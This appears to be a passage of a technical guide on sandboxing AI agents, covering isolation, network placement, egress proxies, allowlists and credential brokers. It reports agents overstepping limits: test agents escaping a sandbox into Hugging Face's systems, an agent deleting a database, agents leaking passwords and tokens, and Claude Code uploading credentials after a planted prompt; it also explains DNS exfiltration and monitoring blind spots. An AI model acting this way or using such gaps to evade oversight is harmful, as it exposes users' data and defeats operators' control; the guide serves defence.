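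The shop has reason to be stricter than Amazon, because an outsider can plant text in its logs and so influence the scripts the model writes. If those scripts ran in containers on the production servers, one kernel flaw could let an attacker take over those servers. The cheapest improvement is to run the scripts on separate machines that hold nothing else of value. There, gVisor is a reasonable minimum, and a microVM is better where the hosting allows it. According to Uchibeke's summary, NVIDIA's guidance goes further and recommends full virtualisation.

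Leaks through shared caches matter less when all the sandboxes on a machine belong to one company. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of five sandbox engines, excludes such leaks between customers because it assumes a single operator. A hosted provider may run different customers' code on the same hardware, so a customer should ask which level of isolation the provider uses. E2B, for example, uses microVMs, and Modal uses gVisor.

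### How long each sandbox should live

The shop could create a new sandbox for each command or each alert, or keep one running all day. The choice depends on how long a sandbox takes to create and what builds up inside it.

Yan and colleagues measured creation time on an Amazon cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that places containers across many servers. For 300 seconds, a single client repeatedly created a small sandbox, ran one command in it and deleted it. The median creation took 2.18 seconds without the two network guards and 3.71 seconds with both. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but at those speeds 300 seconds is enough time for roughly 140 creations without guards and 80 with them.

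The first guard blocks outgoing traffic. The second limits which machines can send commands to the sandbox. The team added it after an unrelated container ran commands in sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was already blocked. Together the guards add about 1.5 seconds, which is a small delay for the protection they provide.

Creating a separate guarded container for each of the 60 tool calls for an alert would take nearly four minutes, while creating one for the whole alert would take 3.7 seconds. A process sandbox that met Sandlock's 10-millisecond goal would add only 0.6 seconds across 60 commands, so using a fresh one for each command would be practical.

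Downloads can affect creation time more than the choice of guards does. In a separate set of records from Amazon, with much larger images (the packaged files a container starts from), the median creation took 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image first and 4.1 seconds when the image was already there.

A long-lived sandbox avoids these waits but keeps whatever earlier tasks leave behind. The shop's sandbox would accumulate installed packages, background processes, any keys that a tool had saved, and log excerpts containing customer data. Anthropic also warns that an injection left in files or memory that persist between sessions loads again each time the agent starts.

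Resetting the code repository doesn't always clean a used sandbox. Amazon's team reused sandboxes for grading, which means running tests on code that a model has written. They planted leftovers in some of the sandboxes and compared two ways of cleaning up. After the usual commands for resetting a repository, 64 of 787 gradings were wrong. The second method compared files, packages, settings and processes with a record of the original state, and no gradings were wrong. Because the team planted the leftovers, the 64 errors don't show how often ordinary reuse goes wrong. The second method also has gaps, such as shared memory, which it skips by default.

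Starting a new shell does not reset the sandbox. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, starts a new shell for every command. This resets variables and the current folder, but any files the last command wrote to the sandbox remain.

For the shop, one sandbox per alert is a sensible compromise. Scripts in the same investigation can share files, and text planted in one alert's files can't affect the next alert. But the saving disappears if deletion fails. In one of Amazon's stress tests, cancelled requests left 5,904 sandboxes running until an automatic clean-up at the end of the job. Another manager, OpenSandbox, left 191 sandboxes running after 215 cancelled requests in a test where sandboxes had a four-hour lifetime. A short maximum lifetime, enforced by something other than the program that requested the sandbox, limits both the bill and the exposure.

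### Warm pools, snapshots and the hourly price

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes that are already running but not yet in use. In three pairs of training runs at Amazon, a pool cut the wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. The runs with a pool reserved 2.46 times as much processor time as those without, mostly because sandboxes sat idle. The runs didn't show that training became faster once under way.

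The waste depends on how long unused sandboxes stay in the pool. When the team replayed recorded demand with an idle limit of 300 seconds instead of 2,100, idle time fell by about half, and the pool still served at least 94.5% of requests.

The shop probably doesn't need a pool. Its 200 alerts arrive over an eight-hour working day, an average of one every 2.4 minutes. Each investigation lasts several minutes, so saving 3.7 seconds would make little difference. Its harness could also start creating the sandbox while the first log search runs.

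Snapshots save the state of a running sandbox so that new sandboxes can start from the copy. In Amazon's comparison, CubeSandbox restored a microVM from a snapshot in 0.08 seconds, but the microVM was smaller than the other systems' sandboxes, and 123 of 603 first commands needed a retry. *Readie* (2026) uses snapshots with a script's software libraries already loaded in memory, and reports shorter start-up and total times on 15,000 scripts.

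Making sandboxes faster can weaken their isolation. *Readie* warns about designs that let separate requests share live memory. Even without sharing, every sandbox started from a snapshot will contain any password that was in memory when the snapshot was taken, so a company should take snapshots before credentials or customer data enter the sandbox.

In traces from two of Amazon's training campaigns, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. *TideSand* (2026) found that agents use the processor in bursts but continue to occupy memory between bursts. Memory may therefore determine how many sandboxes fit on a server.

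Amazon calculated the effect on price using an October 2026 list price of $4.752 an hour for a server with 96 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory in its Mumbai region. If each sandbox gets 2 processors and 8 GiB, the server has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. A full server therefore costs about 23 cents per sandbox-hour, and a half-empty one about twice that. These figures cover only the server, so a comparison with a hosted service's price should also include the cost of the staff who run the cluster.

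Amazon's team had started with a managed service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter. At the time, it offered only one sandbox size, didn't accept custom images, and allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions by default. Bursts of requests exceeded its rate limits, so the team built its own service. The shop's 200 alerts a day would stay far below those limits, but it might still need a custom image for its diagnostic tools.

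### Sandboxes that silently do not apply

All of this spending is wasted if the code runs outside the sandbox. As described earlier, Claude Code's command sandbox fails open by default, meaning that work continues without the sandbox if it breaks. An administrator can change a setting to make it fail closed, so that work stops instead.

GitLab's agent jobs, which it calls flows, behave similarly and use Anthropic's open-source sandbox software. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the software is missing or lacks the system rights it needs, the flow runs without protection and leaves a warning in the job log. The administrator's network rules also stop applying, so the job can contact anything its machine can reach. GitLab chose this behaviour to keep flows running.

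An administrator can require the sandbox, so that a job fails rather than running without it. But this setting only checks that a command with the right name is available. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program runs under that name, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. The setup script also runs outside the sandbox, and GitLab's *security considerations* lists the access tokens present while it runs, including one belonging to the user who started the flow. GitLab suggests a firewall on the machine that runs the jobs, which would limit network access whether or not the sandbox starts.

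Unless the developer specifies a sandbox, the Strands Agents toolkit runs commands and file operations directly on the host, with all the permissions of the agent's process. Its documentation describes this default as a convenience for trusted local development. A prototype that works on a laptop can therefore reach production with no sandbox and no error message.

In a live check at Amazon, 6 sandbox containers labelled as cut off from the internet could all reach it. The label recorded what someone had requested, but only a modified version of the creation software installed the blocking rules, and a different version had created these 6. They were test containers, and all 2,540 others with the label did have the rules. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rules.

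A company can catch all of these faults by testing what the code can do, instead of reading settings or labels:

1. From inside a new sandbox, try to contact a server that the company owns and the sandbox should not be able to reach. Check on that server that nothing arrived.
2. Contact a permitted destination. This should work. If it doesn't, the first result proves little, because a broken network would also have stopped the forbidden request.
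3. Try to read a decoy file and a decoy password placed outside the sandbox.
4. Break the sandbox on purpose, for example by starting a job from an image without the sandbox software, and confirm that the job stops.

*How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from the vendor Aident AI, makes the same point about failed requests. It adds private network addresses to the list of targets, along with the address where cloud servers fetch their credentials.

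The company should run the test through every route that creates sandboxes, since the fault at Amazon affected only one of them. It should also repeat the first two steps whenever a sandbox starts, and assign the sandbox no work if either result is wrong. Sandman has a similar probe that compares network access, memory limits and other settings with what the job declared. When the team deliberately declared a wrong time limit and a wrong random seed on 240 new sandboxes, the probe rejected both errors every time.

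### What security staff can no longer see

Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks the processes and files on each computer for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why the software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring, so the whole machine showed up as a single process.

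As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs can help reconstruct an attack but come too late to interrupt it, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in only nine seconds. Some attacks also leave nothing unusual in the logs. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

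How much you can monitor from the host depends on the isolation level. Processes in a process sandbox or a plain container still appear on the host, where monitoring software can inspect them. With gVisor, that software can mostly observe only the Sentry's activity, and with either kind of virtual machine, it can observe almost nothing that happens inside.

The shop could install monitoring software in the sandbox image, but code with administrator rights inside the sandbox might switch it off. Records kept at the egress proxy and the tool gateway are safer because generated code can't reach them. They show what left the sandbox and which tools the agent called, but not what a script did to local files. On its own servers, the shop can use both methods and cut off a sandbox's network as soon as the proxy reports something suspicious. With a hosted sandbox, it should check before signing which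 events the provider exposes and how quickly they arrive.

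## Where the sandbox sits in the network and what it can reach

Code in a sandbox can do harm without breaking out if the network already connects it to something valuable. Which systems the code can reach depends on where the sandbox sits. A company can place the sandbox in the agent provider's cloud, in a separate account or network, in the production network, or on a developer's machine or build runner (a machine that builds and tests code changes automatically).

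### Four locations

A sandbox in the provider's cloud starts with no route into the company's network. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, each Claude Code cloud session gets a new virtual machine, and the user sets its network access to none, limited or full.

When the sandbox runs on the provider's servers, the agent needs a way to reach the company's internal systems. The company can give a system a public address and allow connections from the provider's servers. For example, Anthropic says that a company that restricts its GitHub repositories by network address has to change a GitHub setting before Claude Code's cloud sessions can connect. A tunnel removes the need for a public address. The company runs a small gateway that opens one outgoing connection to the provider, and tool calls to internal MCP servers come back through that connection. Anthropic introduced such tunnels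 as a research preview. They carry only tool calls, so they don't give a script in the sandbox general access to the company's network.

The sandboxes sit in a separate account or network that holds little else. The company's own staff operate it and deliberately open each route to an internal system. They don't have to run the harness themselves, because Anthropic treats where code runs and how tool calls are routed as independent choices.

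When a customer hosts the sandbox, Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for egress controls, because the customer's firewall determines what a compromised tool can contact. A private network that doesn't restrict outgoing traffic may be worse than the provider's cloud, because it has the same access to the internet and is closer to the company's systems.

Placing the sandbox in the production network gives it the shortest route to internal services, and the company doesn't have to run another network. But a compromised sandbox there can try to connect to every service that accepts connections, including the database. If a service accepts any caller from its own network, generated code running in the sandbox can use it too. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) recommends that sensitive services check every caller's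 identity and rights, even when the request comes from a trusted development environment.

A sandbox on a developer's machine can reach whatever the machine can reach, which may include the office network and a private connection to production. A build runner can usually reach the code repository and the systems where it publishes finished software. Protection can differ between the two even within one product. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists a virtual machine and a sandbox for agent jobs on a runner, but no sandbox for agents in a developer's editor or terminal. GitLab documents a separate local sandbox for those.

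| Location | Who operates it | Route to internal systems | What a compromised sandbox could contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud | The provider | Public addresses that admit the provider, or a tunnel for tool calls | Permitted internet destinations, including any internal system with a public address |
| Separate account or network | The company | Individually chosen connections | Those systems, plus anything the firewall leaves open |
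| Production network | The company | Direct | Most servers, databases and internal services, unless internal firewalls intervene |
| Developer's machine or build runner | The developer or the build team | The machine's own connections | Anything the machine can contact, unless the sandbox blocks it |

A separate account is the best fit for the shop's diagnostic scripts. They work on log excerpts and server status reports, so they don't need a direct route to the production database. The provider's cloud is a reasonable alternative if the shop has nobody to maintain another network.

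### The outgoing path

When a script in the shop's separate account tries to contact another machine, the firewall around the sandbox should refuse the connection unless it goes to the egress proxy or to an internal system that the shop has deliberately opened. Products don't always refuse connections by default. Docker's *Network policies* describes an experimental version in which new sandboxes could contact the whole internet, and the default rules blocked only private networks, the user's own machine and a few similar addresses. In Docker's more recent documentation, the default is to deny everything.

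The experimental version also reversed the usual meanings of its mode names. Its "allowlist mode" permitted everything that no rule blocked, and its "denylist mode" blocked everything that no rule permitted. Engineers should test what a mode does before relying on its name.

**Name lookup.** Before a program can connect to a named destination, something must look up its numerical address. The program usually asks a name server, which may pass the request to a server run by the name's owner. The request can carry data to an outsider, so a firewall that blocks connections but permits lookups can still let data out. In March, BeyondTrust (2026) reported this gap in the "Sandbox" mode of Amazon's Code Interpreter, which Amazon had advertised as completely isolated. Amazon had closed the gap by 22 April. Four days later, an engineer writing on haitmg.pl found that the service still had it when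 run in a customer's own network without a firewall for lookups.

NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted name servers. A sandbox that sends all its traffic through an egress proxy usually doesn't need outside lookups, because the proxy can look up the addresses of permitted destinations.

A cloud server can query a **metadata service** at a fixed local address for information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. A script that can reach this address may be able to act as the server. Docker's experimental version blocked the address by default, and Amazon made a stricter version of the service the default for Code Interpreter in February 2026. The shop should block the address for every sandbox, since diagnostic scripts don't need it.

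**The egress proxy.** A permitted connection goes to the proxy, which checks the requested destination against the allowlist. The proxy has to run where generated code can't change it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code's command sandbox can reach the internet only through a local connection to a proxy outside the sandbox.

The proxy should check the numerical address as well as the name, because the owner of a permitted name could point it at a machine inside the company. Docker's experimental proxy skipped this check for explicitly permitted names to save time. It blocked all connections that didn't use HTTP or HTTPS, which would stop most direct database connections because they normally use other protocols.

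A **private endpoint** is an address inside the company's network that leads to one service. The shop could use one to let scripts read server status without giving them a route to the servers. A private endpoint for cloud storage also keeps traffic off the public internet, but it may still give access to other customers' storage in the same cloud unless a rule limits it to the company's own account.

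**Package mirrors.** Scripts and builds often need software libraries from public registries. A package mirror is a company server that fetches these libraries and keeps copies, so the sandbox doesn't have to contact the registries. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the alternative of opening the network while the sandbox installs its libraries and closing it before the main work starts. The shop should copy log excerpts into the sandbox only after closing the network, because some packages run code during installation and could send the excerpts out.

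**Inbound ports.** If the harness sends commands by connecting to the sandbox, the sandbox must listen for incoming connections, and a firewall should accept them only from the harness. Amazon's training sandboxes lacked this restriction, which let an unrelated container run commands in them.

Alternatively, a process on the company's side can collect the work from a queue. In Anthropic's *Self hosted environments*, that process reaches Anthropic through outgoing connections. Anthropic never connects into the company's network, so the firewall can refuse all incoming traffic. However, the company has to permit outgoing traffic to Anthropic's API, the same kind of destination that caused the trouble in Cowork.

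### What a proxy can see

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts the request. A simple proxy can read the destination's name but not the encrypted data it passes along. If a script contacts a code-hosting site, the proxy can't distinguish downloading a public library from uploading customer records to a stranger's project.

A decrypting proxy accepts the sandbox's encrypted connection, reads the request, and forwards it over a second encrypted connection to the destination. It can check which operation the script requested and whose account it used, and attach a secret that the sandbox never holds. Cloudflare's proxy can also apply different rules to different sandboxes, because it identifies which one sent each request.

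The simplest useful check limits the types of request a sandbox can send. Cloudflare gives an example that refuses everything except GET requests, which ask for data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar setting that permits only GET and two other read-only types. These limits block ordinary uploads and deletions, but a script can still leak data by putting it in the URL it requests.

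Anthropic's GitHub proxy for Claude Code cloud sessions makes finer checks. It answers GitHub API requests only for the repositories attached to the session, and it refuses to delete branches (parallel versions of the code). In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that the proxy also restricted a session's pushes to its configured branch. According to the current documentation, the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and customers should set that limit in GitHub. A company that relies on a check in somebody else's proxy should therefore retest it periodically.

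Decrypting traffic adds little if the rules still refer only to domain names. Docker's experimental proxy decrypted HTTPS by default, partly to attach credentials, but its filter didn't inspect the content. Docker warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gave access to anything on it, including material other users had uploaded.

Decrypting traffic creates ongoing work, starting with managing certificates. A program checks a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate instead, so every program in the sandbox has to trust the authority that issued it. Engineers must install that authority in each sandbox image and separately update any programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities. Engineers must also protect the authority's private key, since anyone who steals it could impersonate other sites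 to the sandbox.

Some programs accept only one particular certificate, a practice known as pinning, and don't work through a proxy that decrypts their traffic. Docker lets users exempt these programs' destinations from decryption. The proxy then still checks the destination's name but can't inspect the request or attach credentials.

Proxies can also break tools in Anthropic's cloud. The JavaScript tool Bun has known problems fetching packages through the security proxy. The GitHub proxy rejects all GraphQL requests, so the standard commands for managing pull requests and issues fail. (GraphQL is a query language that sends many kinds of operation to a single address.) Claude can use built-in tools or a different GitHub interface for much of this work, but a company's existing scripts may need rewriting.

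An egress proxy can also stop the agent itself from working if it doesn't support a protocol the agent needs. This happened at GitLab on 3 June 2026, after a recent change to its agents' default configuration sent their connections to GitLab through the sandbox's egress proxy. The proxy didn't support WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open for messages in both directions. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that new and uncustomised projects could not start agent workflows until the company reversed the change. Customised agent setups kept working, so a test on one of those would have missed the fault.

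The shop could limit these drawbacks by decrypting only the traffic it needs to inspect. Checking the hostname is enough for an internal service that can only return server status. If scripts or builds can contact a site where outsiders have accounts, the proxy needs to read the decrypted request.

### What an allowlist entry permits

An engineer may add a code-hosting site to the allowlist so that a script can download one library. Unless the proxy checks the request as well as the site's name, the entry also permits everything else the site offers to the public, such as creating a project or uploading a file.

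The Cowork attack described earlier worked because the proxy checked that the upload was going to Anthropic's API but didn't check whose account the request used.

Anthropic fixed this with a decrypting proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a session token when it starts a session, and the proxy passes a request to the API only if it carries that token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also removes a related route by blocking headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the caller's behalf.

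Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because the machine's token can be identified only from there. But code with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. A company that runs its own sandboxes can avoid this by giving each one a separate network identity and making the same check in a proxy outside the sandbox.

Many ready-made allowlists have the same weakness. By default, a new cloud environment for Claude Code can contact every address under amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, including storage services where anyone can open an account. GitLab offers a recommended list of more than 100 entries, including code-hosting sites and cloud storage, but leaves it off by default and warns that the destinations could be used to leak data. Even its minimum list permits the customer's own GitLab site. For customers of the public service, that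 site is gitlab.com, where an attacker can also have an account.

Some traffic bypasses the visible allowlist. In Anthropic's cloud, GitHub operations and calls to connected services take separate paths, whatever level of network access the user chooses. Most destinations for which a user stores a secret also become reachable, even if they aren't on the list. An administrator who sets network access to "none" therefore still has to review the connectors and stored secrets.

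*What domains should I add to my allowlist*, a guide from the security vendor PromptArmor, advises companies to assess each destination for possible leaks before allowing access to it. Much of that assessment is checking whether outsiders can have accounts on the service and whether a caller can make it store, send or fetch something. If either is true, the company should restrict the permitted operations or look for a narrower service.

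Writing such rules for every site would take a lot of work, but a list of names is useful even without them. The list stops a script from sending data straight to a server the attacker owns, as in the example of the planted log text. NVIDIA includes limits on outgoing traffic among its mandatory controls for this reason. The list is weakest against an attacker who knows which popular services it contains.

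### Reach through permitted services

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through a permitted service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues from this that if code in a sandbox can take over a destination on the allowlist, it can also reach whatever that destination can reach. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly treats a compromised service that an agent relies on as a separate class of attacker.

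The reach of a sandbox is everything that its code can contact directly or through a permitted service. To calculate it, start with the systems that the sandbox may contact. Add every system to which any of those can open a connection, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. If C(x) is the set of systems to which x can open a connection, then:

- R₁ = C(sandbox)
- Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ together with C(x) for every x in Rₙ

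The reach is the set R once it stops growing. For the shop, we stop counting at outside systems, because the shop can't see their connections, and we count the open internet as one destination. We leave out the egress proxy and assume that nobody takes it over.

Suppose the production servers send their status to a diagnostics store, and the agent's scripts read it there. The sandbox may contact only this store. The store answers requests but can't open connections, so the sandbox can't reach any other system through it.

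The engineers then add a package mirror so that scripts can install libraries. The mirror fetches public packages from the internet and the shop's own packages from the code repository. The ordinary connections between the shop's other systems now also affect what the sandbox can reach.

| Round | Systems added | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnostics store, package mirror | The sandbox may contact both | 2 |
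| 2 | Open internet, code repository | The mirror fetches packages from both | 4 |
| 3 | Deployment pipeline, ticket system | The repository notifies both of code changes | 6 |
| 4 | Production servers | The pipeline installs releases on them | 7 |
| 5 | Production database, log store, monitoring service | The servers use all three | 10 |

One new entry has raised the reach from 1 to 10, and it now includes all seven of the shop's systems.

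This is an upper limit, because being able to connect to the database doesn't mean having permission to read it. At each step, an attacker would need a function that passes requests on, a flaw in the service or a stolen credential. The mirror's internet connection deserves attention first because the internet is only one service away, while the database is four away. Some steps in the longer chain don't need a flaw either, because the pipeline is designed to install what the repository contains.

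GitLab suggests four measures, which apply well to the shop's mirror:

1. Block the functions that a sandbox never needs, such as the mirror's administration and configuration pages. The sandbox only has to download files.
2. Let the mirror contact only the registries it serves.
3. Watch the mirror's traffic. Downloads for builds are short and repetitive, so long connections, large outgoing transfers or a run of requests for packages that don't exist should stand out.
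4. Secure any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were open to the internet.

The second measure reduces the count most. If the shop gives its sandboxes a separate mirror that can contact three public registries and no internal system, the reach falls from 10 to 5 (the diagnostics store, the mirror and the three registries). If the scripts always use the same libraries, the engineers can put those in the sandbox image and remove the mirror from the allowlist, which brings the reach back to 1. That probably suits the diagnostic scripts, but the builds for the 40 daily code changes are more likely to need new libraries, so they should run in separate sandboxes with a different allowlist.

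The count includes only the systems that code in the sandbox can contact, not those the harness can reach through the tool gateway.

### Keeping the list up to date

A strict allowlist will sometimes block legitimate work. A build may fail because a library has moved to another address, and the only visible error may be a timeout. The agent may then make several tool calls trying other sources. Staff can solve these cases faster if they can see which requests the proxy blocked. Docker's log groups requests by destination and shows whether the proxy allowed or blocked them, which rule applied, how many there were and when the latest one occurred.

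NVIDIA's OpenShell software includes an approval step. When an agent tries to contact an unlisted destination, the operator sees the destination, the program that made the request and, if available, the request type and path, then approves or denies the request. In its sandboxing guidance, NVIDIA also recommends asking for approval again each time an action would break the isolation rules, because permission given once shouldn't cover later connections.

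The workload depends on how often the agent needs an unlisted destination. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the shop's 40 daily code changes needs one and that an engineer takes 15 minutes to assess each request. Engineers would then handle two requests a day, which would take half an hour. A package mirror would remove many of these requests, since new libraries would come from a destination already on the list. It would save staff time but let the agent reach more, which is another reason to restrict what the mirror can contact.

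Someone also has to control the list of permitted destinations. GitLab administrators can choose flexible mode, which lets the people who run a project add destinations to the administrator's list, or strict mode, which lets them only block more destinations. An administrator's list can hold up to 500 permitted domains.

The project's additions to the allowlist are in a configuration file in its code repository. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* notes that branch protection and merge approval cover changes to this file, so a second person can review them. But an agent that proposes code changes may also be able to propose changes to its own allowlist, and a reviewer could easily miss one new line in a large change. If the shop adopts such a product, it should either use strict mode or keep the list in a repository that the agent can't write to.

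Some products make central ownership of the allowlist harder. Administrators of Claude Code's cloud environments can't push one allowlist to every environment. They can create a shared environment with a standard list, but members may also have their own environments. Anthropic's *Network requirements* describes an analysis sandbox on desktop computers where each user manages the list by default and can turn off any group of destinations except package management. Administrators can add settings through a configuration file on each device.

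NVIDIA recommends a company-wide list of blocked destinations that individual users can't override. Docker's current rules support this, because a deny rule overrides any allow rule. But permissions from different policies add up, so if an administrator selects both the "Open" policy and the narrower "Balanced" one, the sandbox can contact everything that no rule explicitly denies.

Allowlists tend to grow because a missing entry stops somebody's work, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble. The shop could record who asked for each entry and why, give it an expiry date, and use the proxy's log to find destinations that no sandbox has contacted for months. It should recalculate what the sandboxes can reach whenever it adds an internal service to the list or gives a listed service a new connection. A review of the list alone would miss the new connection, because the list doesn't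 change.

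## Where the credentials are held

An agent that connects to the production database can do little harm if the database refuses it access. Access depends on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission. A company has to decide how long each credential stays valid and whether the agent's environment ever holds it.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, treats how long a credential lasts and where it is held as separate decisions. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential is useful. If the agent's environment never holds the credential, the agent can't leak it. A company can easily get only one of these right. For example, a broker outside the sandbox may store a password that nobody has changed for three years, or every script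 in the sandbox may be able to read a token that lasts five minutes.

Short credential lifetimes help most when an attacker finds a secret later, for example in a log, a ticket or a saved file. They help less against an agent that acts immediately. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is shorter than the lifetime of almost any practical token.

Agents are also unreliable at keeping secrets. Okta, which sells identity products, spent several months testing agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. According to SC Media, one agent, asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, typed its entire store of passwords and keys into a visible field. Another refused to reveal a token in a chat, then posted a screenshot that showed it. The article gives no failure rates.

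### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to put a key in the sandbox, either in an environment variable or in a file. Cloudflare considers this the least secure of the common methods. Every script in the sandbox can read the key, and a leaked key works from anywhere the service accepts connections until it expires or someone revokes it. OpenAI tells developers to keep credentials out of prompts, task files and generated output, and to mark sensitive settings so that the sandbox rebuilds them at start-up instead of saving them.

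This arrangement persists partly because some tools expect it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells local tool servers that communicate over standard input and output to take their credentials from the environment.

With workload identity, the platform that starts the sandbox gives it a signed statement identifying its workload. The sandbox exchanges the statement for an access token that lasts only minutes. A leaked access token gives an attacker its rights until it expires. A leaked identity statement can be worse, because the attacker may be able to exchange it for fresh tokens. The company can cancel the statement when the agent's task ends.

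Thakker recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere. He also advises checking what else is stored beside the token. A refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, is "a long-lived secret by another name". One agent in Okta's tests gave the researchers a refresh token and only afterwards advised them to revoke it.

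A hijacked agent can still use a short-lived token from inside its own sandbox, and can keep requesting new ones while the session lasts. Another, more practical problem is that many services don't accept workload identities directly, according to Cloudflare, so the company has to build its own service to exchange them.

A company can also build access into a resource when it creates the sandbox. Anthropic's Managed Agents service uses a repository's access token to copy the code into a new sandbox, then connects the local copy to the original. The agent can then fetch and push code without handling the token. Similarly, a sandbox can present a remote folder as a local one, so the agent can use it without handling the storage credentials.

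Whether the token can leak depends on where the set-up process leaves it. Git, for example, can store a token in plain text in a repository's address, where any script can read it. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it stores the token. A company that copies this arrangement should search for the token from inside the sandbox, because an agent may be able to find a token even if it never needs to handle it.

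Even if no credential leaks, the agent can still do whatever the resource allows, such as pushing harmful code. Limits on the resource itself help reduce this risk. For example, Anthropic's Cowork can attach a user's folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

Another option is a proxy that adds the key to outgoing requests. Cloudflare's version can look up a different key for each sandbox. Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep the key from the agent when a service accepts nothing but fixed keys. The script has no key to leak, unless the service repeats it in a reply. But the script can still send the service any request, and the proxy will add the key unless a rule blocks the request. Cloudflare's customers can write such rules, which is useful when the service can't issue keys with narrow permissions.

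A vault behind a tool proxy also limits what the agent can request. The model can only name a tool and supply arguments, and the proxy uses the session's token to find the credentials. If each tool performs one narrow operation, the agent can't invent a different one. It can still use a permitted operation for a harmful purpose, such as searching logs for customers' addresses.

| Arrangement | What a leak gives away | What misuse remains without a leak |
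|---|---|---|
| Key in the sandbox's environment | All the key's rights until it expires or someone revokes it | Anything the key allows |
| Short-lived token from workload identity | The token's rights until it expires, or longer if the identity statement leaks | Anything the token allows, with renewals while the session lasts |
| Access built into a resource | Nothing if the secret stays outside, otherwise the resource's token | Anything the resource allows |
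| Proxy that adds the secret | Usually nothing | Any request to that service that the proxy's rules allow |
| Vault behind a tool proxy | Usually nothing from the sandbox, but a stolen session token may work until it expires | Any permitted tool call, with harmful arguments |

The shop should use the vault for log searches, database proposals and tickets, because these are fixed operations. Its diagnostic scripts work mainly on log excerpts and need no credential for those. If the diagnostics store requires a key, a proxy can add a read-only key limited to server status.

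### The February 2026 exercise

An agent that can read a long-lived credential can leak it. In the exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, described at the start, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a harmful prompt, and Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

The result measures how consistently Claude followed one prompt. The researcher tricked only one employee, so we can't use it to estimate how often employees would fall for such an email.

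Anthropic's model-level defences work partly by checking whether an action fits what the user wants. They can check for text in a web page or tool result that would change the task. In this case, the user's own message contained the harmful step, so the step matched the request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same thing.

The same report shows that attacks succeed far less often when they don't come from the user. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 24 out of 25, but a company whose staff paste in prompts from colleagues shouldn't take reassurance from a low score on such a benchmark.

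Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked. A file boundary could have kept Claude from accessing the credentials, and egress filtering could have blocked the upload. In Claude Code's command sandbox, protecting the credentials file requires an extra rule.

A short-lived token in the same file would have leaked too, but the attacker would have had to use it before it expired. With a broker, there would have been no cloud key to send. The attacker could instead have written the prompt to make Claude use the broker's access, for example to copy private data somewhere the attacker could read. The broker would have needed a rule to block that request.

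After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### One call with a session token

A broker can avoid storing a powerful key for every service by obtaining a narrow token for each call. The usual method is token exchange, an extension of OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how a program presents one token and receives another for a particular service.

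Suppose Maya, an engineer at the shop, asks the agent to look further into the checkout errors. The harness receives a session token that names her. The model then requests the last fifteen minutes of checkout logs:

1. The harness sends the search to the tool gateway with the session token. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives this token.
2. The gateway checks that the session token is current and meant for the gateway. It also checks that its rules let this agent search the checkout logs.
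3. The credential broker sends the session token to the shop's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It adds a second token that identifies the agent, names the log store as the destination and asks only for permission to read. It also proves its own identity.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and whether the agent may act for Maya. It returns a new token that works only at the log store, permits only reading and expires after 60 seconds.
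5. The gateway sends the search with the new token. The log store checks the token, runs the search and returns the entries. The gateway passes only the entries to the harness.

If the new token leaks, an attacker can read logs for at most a minute, and only from a machine that can connect to the log store. The 60-second lifetime comes from the worked example in the standard. Another example uses an hour, and the standard lets whoever runs the authorization server choose the lifetime.

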